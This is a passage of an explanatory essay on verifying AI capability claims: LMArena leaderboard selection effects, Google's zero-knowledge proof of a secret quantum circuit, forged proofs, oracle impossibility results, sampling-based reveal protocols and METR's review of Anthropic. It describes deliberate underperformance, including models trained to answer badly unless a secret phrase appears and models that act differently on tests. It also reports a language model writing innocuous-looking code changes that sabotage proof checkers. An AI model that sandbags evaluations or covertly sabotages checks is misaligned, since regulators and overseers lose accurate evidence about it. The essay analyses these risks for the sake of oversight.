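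Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a broader complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on LMArena's separate image leaderboard. Developers could publish only their best result and keep the rest private. To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

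LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations put the gain from private testing at about 100 points for ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the models vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also points out that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise.

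LMArena is probably right that the effect is much smaller than 100 points. But it can't answer the complaint by pointing to noise, because developers exploit noise when they publish the best of many results. Even an 11-point gain can move a model up several places when four models are within 17 points of each other. LMArena's better argument is that private testing helps developers find their best model. If one variant really is better, choosing it is sensible and it deserves its higher rating. But fresh votes are needed to tell whether a variant is better or was just lucky.

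In May, LMArena (2025) adopted a rule for developers who test more than ten variants at the same time: the released model's rating is provisional until it has received 2,000 votes after its release. This helps but may not be enough, because if LMArena pools 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about 7 of the 11 points of bias remain. Using only the new votes would remove the bias entirely but widen the margin of error. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, perhaps to three at a time. Publishing every score would give outsiders the number of attempts, which they need to correct for selection.

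### Scores as lower limits

A model that gets 80 per cent of fresh questions right can evidently answer questions of that kind, but one that gets 20 per cent right may be able to do much better with different instructions, worked examples, more time to reason, a search tool or further training. Extra attempts may also raise the score, as pass@k results show. Extra attempts matter a great deal for tasks such as writing an exploit, where the user can easily tell which attempt worked.

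The proof system's rounding and its limit on text length can lower a score, and someone may also lower it on purpose. A laboratory hoping for permission to release its model could test it with poor instructions, or train it to answer badly unless the question contains a secret phrase. Ordinary safety training can have a similar effect without any bad intent. A model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero, but the knowledge may still be in its weights, and someone who stole them might be able to train the refusals away. A model that can tell a test from real use might also underperform without anyone intending it. In all these cases, the proof correctly shows that the committed weights produced the wrong answers or refusals, but it doesn't show why.

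The statistics can set an upper limit on a model's accuracy just as well as a lower one. If a model gets 200 of 1,000 fresh questions right, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true accuracy at no more than 24.8 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. But this limit applies only to the tested combination of weights, instructions, tools and number of attempts, so it doesn't cover the same model with a better prompt. Luck and colleagues' audit for accuracy guarantees only a lower limit, which is that a model that passes is at least nearly as accurate as the target.

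A valid proof can support the claim that a model is at least as capable as its score suggests, but rarely the claim that it is no more capable. The regulator can get a better estimate of the model's full capability by choosing the instructions itself, or by having specialists spend several weeks trying to raise the score. The laboratory can then prove that none of their methods got the model above 30 per cent, though the specialists cannot try every possible prompt.

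Even the lower limit applies only to success on the test, which may not be the capability people have in mind. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70 per cent. A claim about knowledge should allow for this, or the tester should ask for written answers. A score of 70 per cent on questions about growing a pathogen also does not show that the model can guide a novice through the laboratory work, where contaminated samples, missing equipment and mistakes in handling cause problems that the questions may not cover.

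## Has anyone proved a secret capability this way?

The closest precedent concerns a quantum algorithm, not an AI. In March 2026 Google said it had found a much more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. It kept the method secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had such a method.

### Google's hidden circuit

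Elliptic-curve cryptography and Pedersen commitments both rely on the difficulty of recovering x from xG. A large enough quantum computer could do this with Shor's 1994 algorithm. No such machine exists yet, and the size required depends on the circuit, the list of operations the machine carries out. The number of logical qubits (error-corrected quantum bits) determines the machine's size. The number of Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations on three qubits, largely determines the running time.

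Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced two versions of the attack on 256-bit keys. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Of the best earlier designs, one needed over 2,200 qubits and 200 million gates, and another needed about 1,100 qubits but over 100 billion gates. With the new circuits, a suitable quantum computer could work out a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it is recorded.

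Google's team had always published such circuits in full, but this time it feared that doing so would help attackers. It also wanted to give the owners of vulnerable systems figures they could trust. The paper argues that unsupported estimates could themselves damage public confidence in cryptocurrencies. According to Google's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the company also consulted the US government.

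The proof covers only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. For the version with fewer qubits, it shows that Google has a circuit with a given SHA-256 hash that

- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in total, and
- correctly adds points on secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, for 9,024 test inputs derived from the circuit itself.

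The limits for the other version are 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

Readers can get from the single step to the whole attack with published formulas. The attack needs 512 additions if it does them one at a time. Grouping them in sixteens leaves 32, and known shortcuts remove four more. Each remaining addition also needs 3 × 2¹⁶ gates to look up numbers in tables, so the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

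This is within the announced 90 million. Another 16 qubits bring the 1,175 to 1,191, which is within the announced 1,200.

Nobody needed a quantum computer to test the circuit, because Google used only kinds of operation that an ordinary computer can simulate. It wrote a checking program and ran it in SP1, a zkVM. The program does the following:

1. It hashes the secret circuit and publishes the hash with the limits on qubits and gates.
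2. It uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 pseudorandom inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and compares the results with the correct sums.
4. It accepts if all the results are right and the circuit is within the limits.

A circuit that gave wrong answers for more than 1 per cent of inputs would pass with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. The probability has to be this small because, as with any Fiat–Shamir proof, a cheat could make trivial changes to a bad circuit and get new test inputs each time. A circuit that is right for 99 per cent of inputs is good enough, since Shor's algorithm tolerates a few wrong additions.

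The run took billions of processor steps. SP1 proved them in pieces of about four million instructions, combined the proofs, and wrapped the result in Groth16 to make it zero-knowledge. Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind the paper describes could forge the proof.

Google kept both circuits secret. The statement does reveal that they do ordinary arithmetic on quantum data and that the attack groups its additions, but recent published attacks use both techniques too.

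### Cloudflare's response

On 7 April Cloudflare (2026), a company that handles a large share of internet traffic, moved its target for full protection against quantum attacks to 2029. Its announcement cites Google's proof but calls another result from the same day the bigger breakthrough. In it, the company Oratomic estimated that a different type of quantum computer could break such keys with only 10,000 physical qubits. Like Google, Oratomic left out crucial details, but it offered no zero-knowledge proof. Google had set its own 2029 deadline on 25 March, according to *Cloudflare Joins Google* (2026), and Cloudflare may have wanted to match it. The proof was therefore one of several reasons for Cloudflare's new target.

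Cloudflare doesn't mention checking the proof. It also describes Google's result as an attack on P-256, a curve that many websites use, but the proof only covers secp256k1. The difference matters because secp256k1 has a special form that lets a circuit do the arithmetic with fewer gates. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) gives figures for a similar circuit that somebody else later published. In those figures, a version that works for any curve of this size needs about 50 per cent more gates than the secp256k1 version. Cloudflare would probably have made the same decision anyway.

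### A valid proof of a false claim

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (17 April 2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, presented a proof for a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. The proof passed Google's verification, but the firm had exploited errors in Google's checking program rather than found a better circuit. One error let the circuit perform operations that the program didn't count, and another let it perform steps that are impossible on a quantum computer. The circuit actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates. A claim of zero Toffoli gates looks suspicious, but the firm could have chosen a more believable number.

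Google corrected the program and published new proofs for the same circuits. Trail of Bits agrees that the errors don't affect Google's scientific claims. It also says it could find the errors only because Google had published the program with thorough instructions.

The cryptography had worked as designed. A zero-knowledge proof of this kind shows that the prover has an input that a particular program accepts, and Trail of Bits did have one. For the first two and a half weeks, including the day of Cloudflare's announcement, anyone who knew about the errors could have produced an equally valid proof. Readers therefore had to trust that Google had not exploited its own errors, even though the proof was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

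The same thing could happen with the pathogen test. Suppose the marking program mistakenly awards two marks for any answer containing a certain symbol. A laboratory whose model got 40 questions right could add the symbol to those answers and prove a score of 80. If the answers were public, somebody might wonder about the symbols, but nobody outside the laboratory sees them. The regulator should write the checking program itself, or pay people to attack it before relying on any proof.

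A compiler can introduce errors into a correct program when it translates it into machine instructions, and the proof covers the translated version. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, tested 88 known compiler bugs and found that 48 could make a program in SP1 produce a wrong output. This seldom happens by accident. When they built 13 existing programs with faulty and corrected compilers, the compiled versions were identical in 447 of 552 cases, and they found no difference in behaviour in the rest.

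Deliberate sabotage is a more realistic danger. Tan and colleagues asked a language model to trigger one of the bugs in each of 20 projects by writing harmless-looking improvements. It succeeded in 11, at a typical cost of $40 per project. Most of these changes only made the program fail on valid input, but four made it produce a wrong output. Reviewers who read the source code would see nothing wrong with it. A laboratory that writes its own checking program could do this even more easily than an outside contributor, so the regulator should also choose the compiler.

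Other errors have been found in zkVMs and the software they depend on. In 2026 the security firm zkSecurity's AI tool discovered that an error in a library for OpenVM, another zkVM, let provers forge the result of a cryptographic check. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown errors in several zkVMs. Developers have fixed all 15, but such errors are sometimes exploited before they are found. Tan and colleagues mention that the payment service Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal in September 2026. Payy's own circuit was correct, but the proof system it used had an error.

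### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, an outsider matched the secret circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gives a complete design that uses about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. Anyone can inspect the design, so it is better evidence that an attack on this scale is possible than Google's proof is.

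Craig Gidney, who found Google's improvement, wasn't surprised. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explains that his team had already published the main idea in a paper on another quantum algorithm that also needed efficient multiplication. He had agreed to the proof partly as a compromise with people who opposed publication and partly because he thought it would be fun. He now objects that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find, and that criminals can learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

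Google's announcement prompted a public contest to find better circuits. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than 100 people took part, with the help of AI agents. By 26 July their best circuit needed 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The product of the two numbers is about 1.5 billion, half the figure for Google's lower-gate circuit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the contest's circuit does an easier task, where one of the two points is an ordinary number, not quantum data. A version adapted to the full attack needs 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, still better than Google's on both counts.

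The proof hid the circuit, but it couldn't stop others from having the same idea. Because nobody has a machine that can run the attack, this did little harm, but two months of secrecy also brought little benefit. Owners of vulnerable systems need years to replace their cryptography. This method better suits a secret that only has to last until somebody installs a patch.

### Proofs that software has a flaw

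A researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software can tell everyone, including attackers, or tell only the maker, who may ignore it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the researcher instead convince users that the flaw is real without showing them how to exploit it.

Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built a system for this, *Cheesecloth*. A researcher uses it to prove that they know a secret input that makes a public program do something forbidden within a stated number of steps. The researcher and the verifier need an exact definition of "forbidden", such as writing outside the memory set aside for the data or sending one user's secrets to another. Cheesecloth translates the program into instructions for a simple imaginary processor, then proves that the run followed the processor's rules and that the forbidden event happened.

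| Program | Instructions | Steps in the run | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 megabytes |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 gigabytes |
| OpenSSL, a cryptography library | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 gigabytes |

These times are for a machine with 128 processor cores. The protocol is also interactive, which is a serious drawback for a warning meant for the public. Even so, it was a big step forward from two earlier systems. One had handled snippets of up to 50 lines of code, and the other had handled hacking puzzles of up to 51,000 steps on a small microprocessor.

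The OpenSSL flaw is Heartbleed, which became public in 2014. A user could send a server a short message, ask for it back and lie about its length. The server would return the message along with whatever came next in its memory, which might include another user's password.

A program leaks a password if two runs that differ only in the password send different data to the attacker. Proving both runs would take a lot of computation, so Cheesecloth follows a single run and labels the password with the connection it came from. The label stays with the data as the program copies it, and if the data goes out on a different connection, the program has leaked it. When Cheesecloth can't determine whether some data still depends on the password, it doesn't count that data as a leak, because the verifier wants proof of an actual leak. Following one run made the statement to be proved about 31 per cent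 smaller than one covering two runs. The verifier learns the type of flaw, the kinds of instruction involved and a limit on the number of steps, but not that the flaw is in the code that returns messages.

Smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain, are an easier target because they are small and run by exact public rules. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how a researcher could publish the state of the blockchain before and after an attack, such as a full account and an empty one, and prove that a secret series of transactions leads from one to the other. *zkPoEX*, an open-source tool by zkoranges, offers proofs of this kind.

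Cuéllar and colleagues used only flaws that were already public and had patches. Babbush and colleagues say earlier work generally seems to have done the same, whereas their own proof was for a new attack.

No AI developer is known to have published such a proof for a flaw that its model found. Anthropic used hashes for the Mythos findings. In July 2026 it simply published two attacks that Mythos had found, one on the HAWK signature scheme and one on a weakened version of the AES cipher (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies are withholding their methods for the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December.

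AI developers have some good reasons not to produce these proofs. The people who maintain the software need the full details to repair it, so a proof would be useful only to outsiders, who can often wait for the patch. In addition, many serious flaws are in operating systems, which are far larger than OpenSSL. Google's proof shows that zkVMs can now handle billions of steps, but an operating system would have to run on a simulated computer inside the zkVM, and each step of the operating system would take many zkVM steps.

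### What made these claims suitable

The secret was small in all these cases. The image that exploits the flaw in GRIT is about 12 kilobytes, and each of Google's circuits has at most 17 million operations. Llama 4 Maverick, by comparison, has 400 billion weights, and a proof of inference has to account for them to establish anything about the model's answers.

The tests were also public. Anyone can add two points on a curve, so Google could generate 9,024 questions and their answers at no cost and had no need to hide them. The questions came from an exactly defined population, so "right on at least 99 per cent of inputs" has a precise meaning. A regulator with a test on pathogens has to pay virologists to write the questions and then argue about what the questions represent.

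Nobody had to judge the results, either, because a sum is right or wrong and a program either writes outside its memory or doesn't. The proofs also didn't depend on who had designed the circuit or the exploit, so they could not have established that an AI model found it. A hidden proof of a theorem has the same limitation.

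## When must the evidence be revealed instead?

Google could keep its circuit secret because an ordinary program could do the whole check. Many claims about AI depend on an oracle, an outside source such as an examiner, a biology laboratory or a live website, whose answers no program can supply. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (October 2026) that no general method can check a claim in zero knowledge if the check depends on an oracle. The AI laboratory then has to show its evidence to somebody, though it can often choose who sees it, when, and how much.

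### Why an outside answer is different

One of their examples is a company whose AI has designed a drug. A prospective partner wants evidence that the molecule binds to its target and isn't toxic, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret. The partner needs a sample to run the tests itself, but a chemist can work out the structure from it.

In symbols, x is the public statement (the claimed properties), w is the witness (the structure), f is the oracle (the laboratory tests) and D is a checking program that can put questions to the oracle. The claim is that the company knows a w for which

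Dᶠ(x, w) = 1

The prover and the verifier both know x and can query the oracle, but only the prover knows w. For an ordinary claim, the prover can turn every step of the checking program into additions and multiplications and prove that they were done correctly. It can't do this for a toxicity test, because nobody has a program that reproduces the test's results.

Earlier research had shown that a verifier can't in general check such claims much faster than by doing the whole computation. Chiesa and colleagues let the verifier be slow and replace zero knowledge with a weaker requirement, witness hiding, which lets the verifier learn something about the secret as long as it can't work out a complete witness. They prove that even this weaker guarantee is impossible in general.

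### The table of random bits

The proof uses a table of random bits, such as the small one here. Each row stands for a possible molecule, each column stands for a test, and a zero means the molecule passes that test.

| Molecule | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
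| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The claim is that some molecule passes every test, and the witness is 101. Anyone may ask the oracle for any entry, but they have to name the row, just as a real test needs a sample of the molecule.

With three columns, the verifier can read the whole table. With 100 columns, there are 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰, and each has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being all zeros. Someone who knows the right row can check it with 100 questions, but finding it without that knowledge is practically impossible.

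Now suppose there were a protocol that convinced the verifier without the verifier ever asking about the secret row. A cheat could use it when the table has no row of zeros, which is the case about 37 per cent of the time:

1. The cheat picks a row at random and pretends that it contains only zeros.
2. It runs the honest prover's program with that row as the witness.
3. When the program asks the oracle about the row, the cheat steps in and answers "0". It passes all other questions to the real oracle.

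The verifier now receives exactly the messages that an honest prover would send if the row were all zeros. It can also query the real oracle, but the real table differs from the pretended one only in that row. A verifier that doesn't query the row therefore makes the same decision in both cases, so it either accepts a false claim or rejects an honest prover with a true one. A reliable verifier has to query the secret row, and it can't do that without knowing which row it is.

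Chiesa and colleagues also show that, for large tables, three probabilities add up to at least 0.36: the chance that an honest prover fails, the chance that a cheat succeeds, and the chance that someone with the verifier's records can find a valid witness. In a protocol that almost never makes a mistake, the secret therefore leaks at least 36 per cent of the time. Finding it is easy, because one only has to try the rows that the verifier asked about.

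The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle, but some claims that involve an outside answer may still be provable. Real test results aren't random, and similar molecules often behave alike, so a partner might learn something useful by testing a related compound. Some questions also don't contain the secret. If a check depends on yesterday's share price, the verifier can look it up without learning anything about the laboratory's model.

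A second AI doesn't solve the problem either. Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, and it works if one of them is honest. If both know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the single verifier above and can recover the secret.

### Signed answers

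The verifier had to question the oracle because it had no other way to tell a real answer from an invented one. Chiesa and colleagues' solution is for the oracle to sign its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The signed oracle answers a question q with

f̂(q) = (a, σ)

where a is the usual answer and σ is a signature on the question and answer together. For the drug, this works as follows:

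1. The two companies agree on a testing firm and its public key.
2. The firm tests the molecule and signs each result together with the structure.
3. The drug company keeps the structure, the results and the signatures to itself.
4. It proves in zero knowledge that it has a structure, results that support the claim and a valid signature on each result.

The company could also convince its partner by sending the signed results, but that would reveal the structure they contain. The zero-knowledge proof keeps the structure hidden. It is possible because checking a signature is a short, fixed computation, so the statement has an ordinary NP relation that no longer involves the oracle. Chiesa and colleagues show that the method works for any oracle if collision-resistant hash functions exist, and that the partner can check the proof quickly.

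This requires trusting the signer. The testing firm sees the molecule, so it could leak the structure or sign a false result for a bribe. Anyone who steals its key can sign whatever they like. If the oracle is a database or another model, trusted hardware can do the signing, but a person must sign their own opinion.

Human examiners, unlike the oracles in the theorem, can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose an examiner passes a weak essay one time in five. A laboratory that asks five such examiners has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one signed pass, and the zero-knowledge proof would hide the fails. The two sides should therefore name the examiners in advance, and the examiners should number every mark they sign so that the laboratory has to account for all the marks in its proof.

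### Essays, experiments, websites and research

Essays are the simplest example. Suppose a laboratory claims that examiners give its model's essays an average of at least seven out of ten. Three examiners can mark 50 essays and sign the marks, and the laboratory can then prove that the average is at least seven without showing the regulator the essays. The signatures show that the examiners gave those marks, but the regulator has to trust the examiners' honesty and taste because it can't check whether the essays deserved them.

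Testing a claim that a model can help beginners with laboratory work requires an experiment on people. One group might try to grow a harmless virus with the model's help and another without it. A supervisor could sign the number of successes in each group, but would first have to watch the participants closely, because getting help from a biologist would spoil the result. The supervisor might also have to read the model's advice, which the AI lab would want to hide if the same advice would work for a dangerous virus.

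As with web search, the regulator can't repeat a run in which an agent buys train tickets or answers customers on a live website. The website's owner could sign each page. The regulator could also run a copy of the website and sign the copy's responses, but a test on a copy doesn't show how the agent performs on the real site.

Research is the hardest to judge. Experts may need months to decide whether a new idea is important, and they often disagree. The few people qualified to judge it may work for competitors, and they can't forget the idea once they have read it. Signatures would keep the idea from everyone else, but the laboratory would already have told the people most able to use it.

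### Claims that lack a checkable rule

Some claims have no oracle to sign them. If the laboratory says that no prompt can make its model help with a weapon, it has no short witness, because one failed attempt is little evidence that the next will fail. It can show how hard people tried to find such a prompt. A reviewer would want to read the failed attempts, especially the near misses, and find out who made them and how long they spent. The reviewer then has to judge whether the search was good enough. A good reviewer will also ask for access to the model and try things that the laboratory didn't think of.

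In other cases, nobody can write the marking rule beforehand. For a claim such as "Our model made an important discovery", the rule would have to anticipate the discovery. Claims about safety have the same problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their systems are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. She would rather have investigators form hypotheses and look for new evidence, as scientists do, than check a company's own list of claims. Such an investigator decides what to measure after seeing some of the data, so there is no fixed statement to prove.

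### A reveal protocol

A laboratory that has to reveal evidence can still limit what it shows. Suppose it has 1,000 transcripts in which, it says, its model gave sound advice on difficult biology experiments, and only a biologist can tell whether the advice is sound. The two sides could proceed like this:

1. They agree on the claim and the marking. They write down what counts as sound advice, who will judge it, how to settle disagreements and how many bad transcripts would sink the claim.
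2. The laboratory commits to all 1,000 transcripts in a Merkle tree and publishes the root and the number of transcripts.
3. The verifier chooses 30 of them at random.
4. The laboratory opens those 30 and no others.
5. The verifier checks them against the root, and the biologists mark them. A transcript that the laboratory refuses to open counts as bad.

The order matters. If the verifier chose before the laboratory had committed, the laboratory could polish those 30 and neglect the rest.

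If 10 per cent of the transcripts are false, each random choice has a 90 per cent chance of missing them, so the chance that all 30 miss them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Share of false records | 10 opened | 30 opened | 100 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% |

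These figures are for a very large collection. With only 1,000 records, the chance that a sample misses every bad one is slightly lower. The laboratory in the example reveals 30 of its 1,000 transcripts. If all 30 are good, the verifier can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than a tenth of the full set are bad, but it can't conclude that none are. If the claim depends on one remarkable transcript, a random sample will probably miss it, so the verifier has to read that one.

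The calculation assumes that the verifier recognises a false record when it sees one. If 10 per cent of the transcripts are false and the biologists recognise only half of the false ones they read, the chance that they catch none rises from 4 to 21 per cent, the same as if 5 per cent were false and they recognised every one. A transcript also doesn't show who wrote it, so the verifier should ask for a proof of inference or rerun some of the prompts on the committed model. The tree should cover a complete numbered log, so that the laboratory can't leave out its failures.

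The laboratory can reduce the exposure further by giving each part of a transcript its own salted hash. It could then reveal the model's advice but keep the prompt hidden, if the biologists can judge the advice without the prompt. It should also try to use the same sample for all verifiers. If ten verifiers each choose their own 30 transcripts, together they will see about 263 of the 1,000. Choosing the sample with a public random number that nobody can predict or control would let all ten rely on the same 30.

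### The public, a reviewer or a later date

Publishing the opened records gives the strongest check, because anyone can dispute the grading. Cotra gives three reasons for publishing as much evidence as possible. Companies learn what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves, and they can rarely share this privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from fast progress, can join the debate. People can also judge whether the evaluators are incompetent or too friendly to the company. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgment on every difficult question.

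Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues against publishing all of its safety information because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. In October the company announced that it had therefore started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they cannot own shares in the company they evaluate.

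Like a signed oracle, a reviewer sees the secret and publishes a judgement on it, but without cryptography everyone else must rely on the reviewer's honesty and skill. How much they can rely on the judgement depends partly on who controls the text. METR worked under two sets of terms in the autumn of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither and asked only for small changes, so the public saw the whole review, but its evidence was thin because it relied entirely on a report that Anthropic had written. In METR's later work, its staff had far better access and the right to say when Anthropic had removed something. Their judgement was much better informed, but Anthropic removed so much that the public saw only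 a small part of the evidence behind it.

The third possibility is to wait. Attack methods become harmless once everyone has replaced the vulnerable software, and training methods lose most of their commercial value in a few years. Waiting doesn't help a regulator who has to decide this month whether the laboratory may release a model. But the laboratory can show the evidence to a reviewer now, publish a hash of it, and reveal the evidence to the public later. The public could then check whether the reviewer had judged well, which gives the reviewer good reason to be careful.

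### The weaknesses that nobody would name

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect NIST's newer standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They don't name an algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

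They had told the US government first and agreed with it on what to disclose and when. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two official notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. After a briefing from the US, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

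These confirmations are strong evidence. Government agencies employ cryptographers who can follow an attack step by step and would probably notice if it were wrong. The independence of the British check is less clear, because a briefing can mean anything from a summary to the full mathematics.

The public could check almost nothing independently. People could see that two competing companies and two governments broadly agreed, and that both companies had moved up their own switch to the newer standards by several years, to the first half of 2027, but not which systems were at risk or how badly. According to The Rupture Brief, the price of bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on the day of the statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders had little information to act on, because the statement doesn't say whether the elliptic-curve mathematics behind bitcoin payments is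 affected.

The announcement is even weaker as evidence of what AI can do. The statement says that researchers found the weaknesses while testing models, but not how much of the work the models did. The government confirmations cover the mathematics, which doesn't show whether a person or a model found it, just as the hidden proof of a theorem doesn't.

Google had shown in March how to prove that one has an attack without revealing it, and a computer can check many attacks on cryptography, so an oracle was not an obstacle to a proof here. If the companies' attacks are practical, the companies could also have asked the public for a fresh key and broken it. But either approach would have revealed which algorithm they could attack, and they were keeping that secret too. For a claim like this, showing the evidence to a few governments is probably the best course. The companies could also have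 added a salted hash of their findings to the statement at no risk. Because they didn't, when they publish the details, readers will have to trust them, or a government, that these are the weaknesses they had in December.

### METR's view of Anthropic's research

A month earlier, METR had tried to measure how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the gain came from AI doing the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

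METR concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR lists which important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

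The main public evidence is a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can test the models that Anthropic sells, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only those models, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on scores from internal models that outsiders can't test, so readers have to trust those scores even though they can check METR's reasoning about the trend.

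A zero-knowledge proof could have helped with part of this. Anthropic could have committed to its internal models, then proved their scores and that the slope of the trend had risen by a factor of at least 1.5. The proof would have shown that the calculation was correct, but not that the method was the right one. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable methods, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Deciding between these explanations takes judgement. Assessing the figure of 80 per cent does too, because it depends on how fast the work would have gone without AI, which no record can show.

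A human reviewer can also notice things nobody thought to ask for. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A range proof that 1.97 is less than 2 would have been valid, but it would have given the public less information than calling the factor roughly two, as METR suggested.

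The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy ties extra precautions to the pace of AI-driven progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version alone could not have worked this out.

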